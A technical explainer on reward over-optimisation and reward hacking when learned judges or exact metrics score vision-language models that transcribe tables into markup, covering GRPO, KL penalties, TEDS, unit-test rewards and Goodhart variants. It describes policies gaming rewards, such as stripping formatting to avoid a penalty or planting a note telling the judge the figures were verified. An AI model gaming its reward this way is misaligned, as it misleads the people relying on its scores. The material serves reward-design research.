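# Reward over-optimisation when a learned judge replaces an exact metric in reinforcement learning

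## What a reward is and what changes when a model supplies it

In reinforcement learning, a model generates an output, some procedure gives that output a number called the reward, and training adjusts the model to make high-reward outputs more likely. For some tasks, a fixed rule can compute the reward, such as whether a program passes its tests. For many others, no such rule exists or the rule measures the wrong thing, so developers use a second trained model to supply the reward. Reward over-optimisation happens when training optimises a flawed reward too far, so that the reward keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure gets worse.

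In *Visual-ERM*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained an open vision-language model with eight billion parameters to look at a picture of a table and write HTML, Markdown or LaTeX that a computer can use to redraw the table. They trained the model to do the same for charts and vector graphics. The model being trained is called the policy. For each picture, it defines a probability distribution over all the markup it could write. A rollout is one output that the trainer samples from that distribution and scores.

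Suppose the picture shows revenue for two years, under a header cell that spans both columns. One rollout reproduces the table correctly. Another puts the header over the first column only, a third changes 18.4 to 13.4, and a fourth leaves a bracket open and does not render. The reward gives each rollout a number, which is the only information about its quality used in training. Whoever chooses the reward therefore decides, knowingly or not, whether a misplaced header is worse than a wrong digit.

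### From scores to a changed policy

A common algorithm for this step is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy writes a group of rollouts for the same picture. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation to get that rollout's advantage. Training then makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely, and limits how much a single update can change the policy. Rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5 give advantages of about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, and so do rewards of 0.92, 0.91, 0.91 and 0.90. Arbitrary differences of a hundredth between a judge's scores therefore affect the policy as strongly as differences that separate a good table from a bad one.

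Best-of-n uses the same scores without any training. The policy generates n outputs for one picture, the judge scores them, and the user keeps the output with the highest score. That output may be the best table of the n or the one the judge overrates most.

### Measuring and limiting the change

Both methods change how often each output appears, and the usual measure of the change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With P for the new policy's distribution and Q for the starting policy's, it is

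KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · ln( P(y) / Q(y) ),

where the sum runs over every possible output y. Suppose that the starting policy writes the header as one merged cell half the time and as two separate cells the other half, and that after training it writes the merged cell 90% of the time. Then the divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161, or about 0.37 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Had the merged cell started at 1%, reaching the same 90% would have taken 3.8 nats. The measure becomes large, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out, when the new policy puts substantial probability on outputs that the starting policy hardly ever produced.

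The trainer estimates the KL divergence between the two policies, because computing it exactly would require summing over every possible string of markup. It samples rollouts from the new policy and averages the difference between the log-probabilities that the two policies assign to them. The divergence is easier to compute for best-of-n because it depends only on n. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives it as ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

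A KL penalty puts this measure into the objective. Training then maximises

average reward − β · KL(new policy‖starting policy),

where β sets the price of moving away. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give two reasons for the term. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps the outputs close to those on which the reward model trained. With a learned judge the latter is the one to worry about, since nobody has checked its scores on outputs far from its training data.

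Lambert derives the exact solution to the penalised objective. The best policy multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. If two outputs were equally likely at the start and their rewards differ by 0.1, the higher-scoring one ends up with 88% of their combined probability at β = 0.05 and more than 99.99% at β = 0.01. The shift is the same whether the 0.1 comes from a better table or from a mistake by the judge.

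Published values of β vary. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, and Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Table2LaTeX-RL*, used 0.02 for tables. GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, so these values cannot be used directly in the formula above. Many recent recipes have no penalty. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, names GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two recent Chinese models, and links the penalty's smaller role to rewards that a program can verify, which he considers much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models. Anyone who reuses such a recipe with a learned judge will also be training without the penalty.

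### Where the number comes from

An exact metric computes the score by a fixed rule from the output and a reference. The standard metric for tables is Tree-Edit-Distance Similarity (TEDS), which treats two pieces of markup as trees and counts the edits that turn one into the other. Unit tests and final-answer checks in mathematics are also exact metrics. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) recommends rules wherever a rule can validate the answer, because they are "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". This argument concerns only reliability, and a rule that can't be manipulated may still measure the wrong thing.

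A learned judge is a trained model that returns the score. It may be a reward model, built to output a number, or a general language model prompted with grading instructions. DeepSeek used a reward model to check whether responses matched free-form reference answers, and also to score creative writing, which had no reference answers.

Hybrid rewards first process the output with an ordinary program and then apply a judge to the result. Liu and colleagues render the markup and give the rendered image and the original picture to a model they trained to list the differences. *CSPO* (2026) uses a parser to split LaTeX code into components such as structure, alignment and line style, and has a language model grade each one, so that a fault in the alignment does not lower the structure score. In *TRivia* (2025), a language model answers questions about the table using only the markup the policy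 wrote, and the reward depends on whether the answers are correct. This makes the judge's job easier, but a wrong digit in a cell that no question covers does not lower the reward. *TRivia* acknowledges that the method can also fail on illegal or repetitive output that forms no valid table.

Huang and colleagues also render the table, but they compare the two images with a fixed formula for structural similarity and add a TEDS score for the structure. Their reward is therefore an exact metric rather than a hybrid, because it involves rendering but no learned model.

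### How a reward model learns from comparisons

People find it hard to give a summary 7.3 out of 10 and mean the same thing by it twice. Choosing the better of two is easier, and most reward models train on such choices. Developers take a language model, add a small layer that outputs a single number r, and fit it with the Bradley-Terry model of preferences. Lambert gives the formula as

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

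If the model scores A at 2 and B at 1, it predicts that a labeller will choose A 73% of the time. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's choice. Here, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B. Training on many pairs pushes the scores of chosen outputs up and those of rejected outputs down.

The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing, and a reward of 3 has no meaning by itself. Stiennon and colleagues fixed a reference point by setting the average score of their human-written reference summaries to zero. GRPO does not need this step, since subtracting the group's mean removes any constant. The loss also does very little to constrain the scores of outputs unlike any in the training pairs, but the reward model still returns a number for them.

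The comparisons have limits too. Stiennon and colleagues collected about 65,000 with unusual care, yet their labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Even a reward model that fitted those labels perfectly would have learned from choices on which careful people differ. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) replaced the labellers with a language model, which judged each pair four times with the two answers in random order. The developers kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner and made sure that chosen and rejected answers had comparable lengths across the dataset, to reduce length bias.

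*Visual-ERM* instead trains its judge on written lists of errors, each with a location and a severity, and the reward falls as the total severity rises.

### Proxy reward, gold reward and over-optimisation

The user of the table model wants markup that a careful reader would accept as the same table. The gold reward is how well the markup meets that standard. The proxy reward is the score that training maximises, whether it comes from an exact metric or a learned judge. Since the gold reward is expensive to measure, experiments often use a stronger measure than the proxy in its place. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with six billion parameters as the gold reward and trained smaller reward models on its preferences as proxies, so that they could measure both scores at any point.

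Over-optimisation is the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls, usually after a period in which both rose. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns reward through an error in the proxy rather than through better work. The two often occur together, but a policy can exploit a small error while its tables are still improving overall, which is hacking without over-optimisation. The literature uses the terms more loosely. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists "reward overoptimization" among the synonyms and closely related terms for reward hacking.

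*DeepSeek-R1* reports that when DeepSeek trained the policy against its reward model for helpfulness, the reward rose while the policy's results on Codeforces, a programming contest site, got worse. A helpfulness model doesn't score contest programming, so the drop is better evidence that the training damaged another ability than that the answers became less helpful. Still, a developer who watched only the reward would have thought the training was going well.

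Testing on new examples, the usual check for overfitting, does not detect over-optimisation, though the two are easily confused. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples and does worse on new ones. In over-optimisation, as Lambert explains, the policy gets better at earning the proxy reward on new inputs as well as old. Suppose the judge cannot tell 18.4 from 13.4 in small print. A policy that has started misreading digits will score equally well on training pictures and new ones, because the same judge scores both.

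| What one measures | Overfitting | Over-optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Training pictures, same judge | rises | rises |
| New pictures, same judge | falls | rises |
| New pictures, independent check of the tables | falls | falls |

Only the last row exposes over-optimisation, and the check must actually be independent. Lambert describes an experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a set of human preferences in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimised a policy against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, the policy's gains on that model stopped carrying over to the other. Such a gap is good evidence of over-optimisation, but its absence is weaker evidence against it, because two models trained on halves of the same data are likely to share many mistakes.

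Anyone who sets up or judges such a run must therefore decide which reward to use, how to test it before training against it, and when to stop. For mathematics, code and logic, *DeepSeek-R1* used rules instead of neural reward models, because its developers had found such models susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training. For general requests they had no rule, so they used reward models, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because they found that more steps might lead to hacking. The table task falls between these cases. It often has a reference and a rule for comparing the output with it, so choosing a reward starts with deciding whether that rule is good enough.

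## Deciding whether an exact text-matching reward is good enough

An exact metric can score a wrong table above a correct one even when it is computed correctly. How often this happens depends on what the metric counts as an error. Metrics for tables usually compare the markup as a string, compare it as a tree, or check a sample of facts about the table.

### Edit distance

The edit distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer string and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity between 0 and 1.

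The reference cell `<td><b>1,250</b></td>` has 21 characters. Suppose one rollout uses `<strong>` instead of `<b>`. Browsers usually show both as bold, so a reader would see no difference. But each of the two tags needs one substitution and five insertions, or 12 edits in total. The output has 31 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 12/31 = 0.61. Another rollout keeps the `<b>` but writes 7,250, which is one edit in 21 characters and gives a similarity of 0.95. If both rollouts are in the same GRPO group, training favours the wrong number over the right one.

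In whole tables, too, text similarity can penalise a harmless change of tag more than a structural error. If a 2,000-character reference has 40 cells in `<b>` tags and the policy uses `<strong>` for all of them, the similarity falls to 0.80. If the policy instead omits one `colspan="2"`, so that a header no longer covers its second column, the similarity is 0.994.

Edit distance works much better for plain running text, which usually has only one correct transcription. Developers often keep it for paragraphs even when they reject it for tables.

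### TEDS

Zhong, ShafieiBavani and Jimeno Yepes (2019), in *Image-based table recognition*, introduced TEDS to score structure and text together. The tree has the table at its root, then the head and body, then rows, then cells. Each cell carries its text and the number of rows and columns it spans. Inserting or deleting a node costs 1. Replacing one cell with another costs 1 if their spans differ, and otherwise costs the normalised edit distance between their texts. Replacing any other kind of node costs 1. An algorithm finds the cheapest set of edits, and then

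TEDS = 1 − (total cost of the edits) / (number of nodes in the larger tree).

Suppose the reference for the revenue picture has a bold header, "Revenue", spanning the columns 2024 and 2025, and one row of figures, 18.4 and 21.0. In compact HTML this takes 159 characters and makes 11 nodes: the table, its head and body, three rows and five cells. If the output omits the header's span, the edit distance is 1, so TEDS is 1 − 1/11 = 0.909. If it instead has 13.4 for 18.4, one character in four is wrong and the edit distance is 0.25, so TEDS is 1 − 0.25/11 = 0.977.

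TEDS still penalises differences in notation. Zhong and colleagues treat a tag inside a cell as a single token, so `<strong>` is no longer penalised six times as heavily as a wrong digit. But in the cell with 1,250, it changes two tokens out of seven, while writing 7,250 changes only one, so the wrong number still scores higher. TEDS also counts the tags that mark header cells, and *PubTables-v2* (2025) points out that a rival metric, GriTS, does not. A policy that writes `<th>` where the reference has `<td>` is therefore penalised a whole edit, the same as for omitting the header's span.

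Zhong and colleagues tested TEDS by damaging correct tables. In one example they moved 90% of the cells in the first row down to other rows, and TEDS fell to 34.9%. In another they gave each character a 10% chance of changing, so that 10.07 became 1a.07, and TEDS was still 93.2%. They presented this as an advantage over an older metric that fell sharply at the first wrong character. It probably is an advantage for ranking table recognisers, but when TEDS is used as a reward, a table full of corrupted figures scores almost as high as a perfect one.

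### Unit tests

Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo (2025) replaced similarity scores with pass-or-fail tests in *olmOCR 2*. They had a general vision-language model write an HTML page resembling a page from a real document, then rendered that HTML and used the image as the training input. Even if the model misread the original page, its HTML was still the right answer for the new image, because the image was rendered from it.

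A program then derived the tests from the HTML. For tables, it picked cells at random and checked their relative positions, for instance that 18.4 was below 2024. Other tests checked that a phrase was present, that a page footer was absent, or that sentences were in the right order. The reward was the share of tests passed, so passing four out of six gave 0.67. The model earned smaller rewards for ending its output properly and for beginning it with the document's metadata. There were 30,381 tests for 2,186 pages, about 14 per page.

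Tests of this kind ignore differences that do not matter. A floating caption can correctly come before or after a paragraph. A test of the paragraph's own order passes either way, but edit distance penalises one of the placements. The weakness of these tests is that they may check only part of the output. If the tests for a table of 160 cells cover 20 of them, they miss a wrong digit in a random cell seven times out of eight. *Falcon Perception* (2026) also notes that these tests do not measure the quality of the full output.

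The table below applies all three metrics to the revenue example. The unit tests check that 18.4 appears below 2024 and 21.0 appears below 2025.

| Change to the output | Harm to the reader | Edit-distance similarity | TEDS | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `<strong>` for `<b>` in the header | none | 0.929 | 0.980 | 2 of 2 |
| `<th>` for `<td>` around 2024 | none | 0.987 | 0.909 | 2 of 2 |
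| "Revenue" covers one column, not two | 2025 loses its label | 0.925 | 0.909 | 2 of 2 |
| 13.4 for 18.4 | wrong figure | 0.994 | 0.977 | 1 of 2 |

Edit distance gives its best score to the output with the wrong figure. TEDS doesn't distinguish a harmless header tag difference from a lost label. The unit tests catch the wrong figure, but they miss the lost label, only because nobody wrote a test for the header.

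olmOCR 2 did improve. On the tables of its developers' own benchmark, the score rose from 72.9 to 84.9. Fine-tuning on newer supervised data accounts for some of that, since it reached 77.9 without any reinforcement learning. The rest came from the unit-test reward together with the averaging of six trained models, and Poznanski and colleagues did not separate the two. The benchmark also uses the same kinds of test as the reward, so it would miss most of what the reward misses.

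### How policies and empty answers exploit exact metrics

Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues (2026) describe what can go wrong with such rewards in the *OCRia-1 Technical Report*. They trained a four-billion-parameter document parser on a reward that summed 34 terms, including TEDS, edit distance and a unit-test pass rate. Twelve of the terms penalised specific faults, such as splitting one table into two.

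Before training, they ran every term on answers they had constructed for the purpose. Some terms returned a fixed middle score when they had nothing to compare. An empty answer gives many terms nothing to compare, and it collected a quarter of the summed score. The tests led to three rules for writing a reward term:

- A term with nothing to compare must return zero.
- A check on order must also require content, because an empty sequence is trivially in order.
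- A check on counts or labels must also require correct placement. Otherwise a table with the right number of rows and columns scores well even if every figure is in the wrong cell.

The formatting tests measured only recall. They checked that bold words came out bold but not that plain words stayed plain, so a policy could raise its score by styling every line. To prevent this, Rangapur and colleagues penalised output with more styling than the page contains.

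That penalty then led to a new exploit. In one training run, they divided each term by its standard deviation within the group of rollouts before adding the terms up. This is a published method for stopping one term from dominating, but it works badly for a penalty that is usually zero. If one rollout in a group of 12 incurs a penalty and the other 11 do not, the standardised value for that rollout is −3.3, whether the penalty was 0.5 or 0.005. The policy learned to avoid the formatting penalty by removing formatting markup. The formatting score collapsed, and the overall score fell with it.

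Of these three cases, only the stripped formatting is behaviour that a policy learned, and it is enough to show that a policy can hack a reward that doesn't use a learned judge. The other two are weaker evidence, because the empty answer was a constructed test and the report gives excess styling as the reason for a safeguard without describing a run in which it happened.

Leaving the terms unstandardised caused a different problem. A term's influence in GRPO depends on how much it varies between rollouts as well as on its weight. In another run, the formatting term came to influence the ranking most within ten steps, the table term's influence halved, and table scores got worse. For the final model, Rangapur and colleagues set the weights by hand and automatically reduced the weight of any group of terms on which the rollouts had stopped differing.

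They also multiply seven of the content scores, including those for tables, by a length gate. With n characters in the output and n* in the reference, the gate is the product of these factors:

- For long outputs, let ρ = n / (n* + 167). The factor is 1 up to ρ = 1.5 and then falls in a straight line to 0 at ρ = 4.
- For short outputs, let ρ = (n + 250) / n*. The factor is 1 from ρ = 0.6 upwards, falls in a straight line to 0.3 at ρ = 0.2, and stays there.
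- For repetition, the factor is 1 minus the share of the output that consists of runaway repetition.

If the reference has 4,000 characters, an output of 8,000 characters keeps 83% of its content credit and an output of 1,000 keeps 50%. The added constants prevent excessive reductions on short pages, where a small difference in length makes a large ratio. Overlong outputs also incur a direct penalty, but short ones do not, because penalising them this way can give an empty output a higher reward than half a page. Under the gate, half a correct page always keeps some credit.

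It is hard to say whether all this produced a better model. OCRia-1 led its developers' comparison on tables, but they credit that mainly to the training data. The same comparison illustrates how a model can score poorly on something its tests leave out. olmOCR 2, whose unit tests do not cover formatting, scored 0.84 out of 1 for text content and 0.02 for formatting. The low formatting score may not have mattered to its developers, who were aiming for clean plain text.

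### Removing differences of style before comparing

The simplest repair is to rewrite both pieces of markup by rule before scoring them. If a program turns every `<strong>` into `<b>`, the correct cell in the first example scores 1.0 and the wrong number still scores 0.95. Zhong and colleagues similarly changed all header cells in their reference data to `<td>`, because their sources were inconsistent, and deleted every cell attribute except the row and column spans.

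Rewriting rules can't cover every formula in a table, because LaTeX has far too many equivalent notations to list. For example, `\frac{a}{b}` and `{a \over b}` produce the same fraction. *StrucTab* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a browser to render the policy's table and the reference with one fixed set of fonts, borders and spacing. A frozen text-recognition model then converts each image back into markup, and TEDS compares the two results. Notations that look the same when rendered should come back as the same markup.

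The reward still compares two texts, but a learned model now reads both from images, so the reward is no longer strictly exact. The model's errors cancel when the two images are identical, but not when the images differ in a detail that it misreads. If it reads both 18.4 and 13.4 as 18.4, the policy's mistake does not lower the reward. On rendered tables from three benchmarks, the reading model reached an average TEDS of 90.4, though some of the shortfall will come from the differences in notation that the method is meant to remove.

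Li and colleagues also replaced the structural half of the reward. They delete all text from the model's table and the reference, list the cells of each row by row, and compare the two lists until the first mismatch in row, tag or span. The score is the number of cells matched before that point divided by the number in the reference. A lost span in the first header cell therefore scores zero, while one in the last cell lowers the score only slightly. They do this because a model writes a table from left to right and early errors spread. When they corrected only the first structural error and let the model continue, later structural errors fell by 75%. But a harmless `<th>` in the first cell also scores zero, so the policy and the references have to follow one convention for header tags.

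They compared the variants on TableVerse-5K, their own set of 5,000 difficult tables:

| Reward used in training | TEDS on TableVerse-5K |
|---|---|
| none (supervised training only) | 84.59 |
| TEDS for text and structure | 86.45 |
| style removed before TEDS | 87.10 |
| first-mismatch score for structure | 87.07 |
| both changes | 87.81 |

The final scores use ordinary TEDS, which should favour the policy trained on ordinary TEDS, but the policies trained on the modified rewards still scored higher. That makes the result more convincing than its size would suggest. However, ordinary TEDS had already produced more than half of the total gain, and removing style added 7.4% to the training time.

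*HunyuanOCR-1.5* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same table reward, half for content and half for structure, as part of a reward for whole pages. The page reward scores plain text by edit distance. For charts, it compares the underlying data and ignores the order of rows and columns, since reordering them doesn't change the data. An output that is too long or ends in a repeating loop gets zero. Several people worked on both projects, so the reuse shows that the team trusted the method, but it isn't an independent test.

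### A separate reference-based reward for each element

*DocPO* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still uses simple comparisons with a reference, but a different one for each kind of element. It scores text by edit-distance similarity, and tables by a version of TEDS that gives structural edits a weight of 2 and content-only mismatches a weight of 1. Formulas that do not compile get zero. For those that do, 80% of the reward depends on whether a learned judge, a small language model, considers the formula equivalent to the reference, and 20% depends on edit distance. The judge agreed with human annotation on 97.5% of 200 randomly chosen pairs, but this is weak evidence of how accurate it would be on the pairs that a policy would produce after training against it.

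In their comparison of rewards, reinforcement learning on edit distance alone lowered the model's score on a hard set of formulas from 86.69 to 85.89. The scores use Character Detection Matching, which compares formulas by their rendered characters and so does not depend on notation. On an easier set, the same training raised the score slightly, from 92.61 to 92.86. With the compile check and the language model, the score on the hard set rose to 87.69.

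For tables, even plain edit distance helped as a reward, raising TEDS on the hard set from 83.20 to 86.01. Tree edit distance raised it to 87.21, but that reward is closely related to TEDS, the final measure.

Another problem is that nearly correct tables all score close to 1. *DocPO* spreads these scores out by raising the reward to a power that grows from 1 towards 9 during training. GRPO already rescales rewards within a group, so the effect depends on what else the group contains. In a group with rewards of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.50, the bad rollout accounts for most of the spread, and the advantages of the first and third rollouts differ by only 0.20. If every reward is raised to the eighth power, they differ by 0.74. In *DocPO*, the growing power raised the score on hard tables from 87.21 to 90.60, a larger gain than switching from string to tree comparison. But the power never changes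 the order of the rollouts, so where the metric ranks a correct table below a wrong one, the model learns that mistake faster.

### When to keep the exact metric

An exact metric needs trustworthy references because it penalises the policy for every difference, even when the reference is wrong. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for French PDF-to-Markdown Conversion* (2026) audited failed unit tests and attributed at least seven failures on tables to the benchmark or to ambiguous annotation. Training references are often checked less carefully than benchmarks, and many are written by other models, including about 61% of those in the reinforcement-learning data for OCRia-1. Sampling the policy several times on each picture helps to find bad references. If the samples match each other but not the reference, someone should check the reference. Generating the picture from the markup, as for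 olmOCR 2, avoids the problem, provided the generated pictures resemble the real ones.

Each input should also have few correct outputs that differ as text. HTML tables of words and numbers meet this condition once a program has standardised the tags. Mathematical answers with several equivalent forms do not, and neither do tables full of LaTeX formulas. A developer can measure the problem by rewriting some references in other valid ways and scoring the rewrites against the originals. If the rewrites score below outputs with real errors, the metric needs one of the repairs above before training.

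Finally, the reward should penalise errors roughly in proportion to the harm they do, which depends on how the output will be used. *ParseBench-2* (2026), which evaluates parsing errors by severity, includes rounded values, dropped units, lost spans and transposed tables among its errors. *HunyuanOCR-1.5*, by contrast, does not penalise transposing the data behind a chart. *DocPO* penalises a lost span twice as heavily as a mismatch in content, which suits someone who wants to republish the table, but an accountant would want the heavier penalty on content mismatches. A text-matching rule can provide that without a learned judge by counting a numeric cell as entirely wrong if any digit differs, although it then gives no credit for getting closer to the right number.

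An exact metric is therefore the sensible default for printed tables when the references are generated or well checked, the markup is standardised and the weights are suitable. A learned judge is worth considering for pictures that have no reference, and for differences in notation or appearance that remain after every repair.

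## Why training finds the errors of a learned judge

Training makes high-scoring outputs more likely, whether or not the scores are accurate. How much more likely an overrated output becomes depends on its score, how often the starting policy produces it, and how strong the optimisation is. For training with a KL penalty, a short calculation gives the exact increase.

### The policy that a KL penalty leads to

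As noted earlier, the best policy under a KL penalty reweights the starting probabilities by exp(reward/β). If Q(y) is the starting policy's probability of output y, r(y) is the judge's score and Z is the constant that makes the results sum to one, the new probability is

P*(y) = Q(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z, with Z = Σ Q(y) · exp( r(y)/β ).

To check that no other policy P does better, solve this equation for the score, which gives r(y) = β · ln(P*(y)/Q(y)) + β · ln Z, and substitute that into the objective, the average reward minus β · KL(P‖Q). The terms in Q cancel and leave

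β · ln Z − β · KL(P‖P*).

The first term does not depend on P. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is largest when P equals P*.

The same formula shows which outputs become more common. For any class of outputs, such as tables with one wrong digit, the derivative of the logarithm of its total probability with respect to 1/β is the class's average score minus the average score of all the policy's outputs. Under weak optimisation (a large β), both averages are close to those of the starting policy. A class of mistakes therefore grows at first if its average score exceeds the policy's average, even if correct outputs score higher still. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to predict which mistakes a robot policy will pick up. As optimisation gets stronger, low-scoring outputs become rarer and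 the policy's average rises, so a class that began above the average can end up below it and shrink.

A real run only approximates this solution, because it stops after a limited number of steps and GRPO rescales the rewards. The direction of a change is therefore more reliable than the exact percentage.

### An example with three kinds of output

Suppose a table model's rollouts fall into three kinds. Correct tables make up 20% and the judge gives them 0.70. Plausible errors, such as a tidy table with one wrong digit, make up 10% and get 0.72. Other failures, such as broken markup, make up 70% and get 0.20. The average score is 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.72 + 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.352, so correct tables and plausible errors both score well above average.

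At β = 0.2, the three multipliers are exp(3.5) = 33.1, exp(3.6) = 36.6 and exp(1) = 2.72. Multiplying them by the starting shares gives 6.62, 3.66 and 1.90, which add up to 12.19. Correct tables therefore end up with 6.62/12.19, or 54%. The same calculation for other values of β gives this table:

| β | Correct | Plausible errors | Other failures | Average judge score | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
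| before training | 20% | 10% | 70% | 0.352 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 54% | 30% | 16% | 0.628 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 61% | 37% | 1% | 0.700 | 1.12 |
| 0.05 | 57% | 43% | 0% | 0.708 | 1.22 |
| 0.02 | 42% | 58% | 0% | 0.712 | 1.33 |
| 0.01 | 21% | 79% | 0% | 0.716 | 1.64 |

As β falls to about 0.1, correct tables and plausible errors, which are tables with a wrong digit, both replace broken tables. The share of correct tables triples, but the share of plausible errors almost quadruples. After that, hardly any broken tables are left, and plausible errors start to replace correct tables because the judge scores them 0.02 higher. Between β = 0.1 and β = 0.01, the share of correct tables falls by 40 percentage points while the judge's average score rises by only 0.016, so on a chart the training reward would seem to have levelled off.

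The judge in this example would pass many tests. If someone drew a correct and an incorrect rollout at random from the starting policy, the judge would score the correct one higher 87.5% of the time.

Best-of-n exploits the same mistake without training. It returns a plausible error whenever the n outputs include one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ. The chance of a correct table peaks at 42% for n = 5 and falls to 12% for n = 20. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a gap of 0.0001 would do the same damage as one of 0.02.

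Now suppose the judge gives the plausible errors 0.65 instead of 0.72. Their share still grows at first, from 10% to 23% at β = 0.2, because 0.65 is far above the average score. It peaks at about 24% near β = 0.15. Stronger optimisation then reduces it to 16% at β = 0.05, 4% at 0.02 and 0.3% at 0.01, where nearly every table is correct.

Luo and colleagues treat these cases as two regimes of the same process. They differ in whether the judge scores the mistake above or below correct outputs, but early in training they are hard to tell apart. At β = 0.2, the share of correct tables is 54% with the worse judge and 60% with the better one, and plausible errors have increased under both.

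### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people use it as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If the score is quality plus random error, the highest-scoring outputs tend to be good, but also to have errors that raised their scores. Their quality is therefore lower than their scores suggest. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.

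In extremal Goodhart, optimisation leads to outputs unlike those for which the relation between score and quality held. The judge may have learned a simplified version of the relation that fits only ordinary outputs, or the relation itself may change. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low when the wind is stronger than the gauge was built for. *Embedded Agency* (2019) relates the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because the change is abrupt.

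Under the reweighting formula, a policy can shift abruptly to exploiting a judge's error as β falls. Suppose a judge scores correct tables at 0.70 and ordinary failures at 0.20, but gives 0.80 to a strange string of repeated header tags. The starting policy writes this string once in a million rollouts and a correct table 20% of the time. The string makes up 0.07% of the trained policy's output at β = 0.02, 10% at β = 0.01 and more than 99.9% at β = 0.005. A developer who inspected 10,000 rollouts before training would have had a 1% chance of seeing the string.

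Causal Goodhart happens when a policy raises its score through a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Suppose that, in the judge's training data, neatly indented markup came mostly from strong models, which also made fewer mistakes. The judge then rewards indentation because it predicts accuracy. A policy that learns to indent its tables scores higher, even though the figures in them are no more accurate.

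In adversarial Goodhart, a second agent with its own goals acts on the measure once it is in use. One form is the cobra effect, named after a story about colonial India in which a reward for dead cobras led people to breed them. A policy that put a note to the judge in a table cell, claiming that an expert had verified the figures, would look like adversarial Goodhart, but the note would be weak evidence that the policy has its own goals. Training can also produce such a note by trial and error if a few rollouts happen to contain one and score well.

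The four often occur together. For someone choosing a reward, the main difference is that simple regressional noise makes the score too optimistic, whereas the others can reduce quality.

### Why independent noise cannot make quality fall

Gao and colleagues give a formula for the regressional effect. It assumes that the proxy reward is the gold reward plus an independent error, and that both are normally distributed. For outputs with proxy score s,

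expected gold = mean gold + (s − mean gold − mean error) · Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error)).

Suppose quality averages 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the judge's error averages zero with the same standard deviation. The fraction is 1/2, and an output that scores 0.80 has an expected quality of 0.65. If the error's standard deviation is 0.20, the fraction is 1/5 and the expected quality is 0.56. A noisier judge makes the score more misleading, but the fraction is always positive, so a higher score still means higher expected quality.

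The KL-penalised solution leads to the same conclusion. Because gold and error are independent, and exp((gold + error)/β) equals exp(gold/β) times exp(error/β), training shifts each separately. The average gold reward rises by Var(gold)/β, as it would with a perfect judge, and the average error rises by Var(error)/β. With both standard deviations at 0.10 and β = 0.1, quality and error each rise by 0.10. The run uses 1 nat of KL divergence, twice what it would need without the noise, and the extra 0.5 nats raises the error without lowering quality.

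Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall in their experiments, so something other than this kind of noise must have contributed. A judge of tables is also unlikely to make independent errors. If it can't read small digits, it overrates precisely the tables in which small digits are wrong.

### An accurate judge can still be hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy is completely safe to optimise. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the average proxy reward while lowering the average true reward. If no switch does this, the two rewards are unhackable.

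A judge can rank every output correctly and still reward a change that makes the policy worse, so it is very demanding to require that a higher proxy reward never come with a lower gold reward. Suppose that the gold reward is 1 for a perfect table, 0.9 for one with a small flaw and 0 for an unreadable one, and that the judge's scores, which serve as the proxy reward, are 1, 0.8 and 0. A policy that always writes slightly flawed tables has a gold reward of 0.9 and a proxy reward of 0.8. A policy that writes 85% perfect and 15% unreadable tables averages 0.85 on both. Moving from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy reward and lowers the gold reward.

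Skalse and colleagues prove that pairs of rewards are normally hackable. A policy's average reward is a sum of the individual rewards, weighted by how often the policy earns each one. If a policy can vary those weights freely, two non-constant rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically. The theorem applies to any set of policies that includes all small variations around some policy. This remains true if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones.

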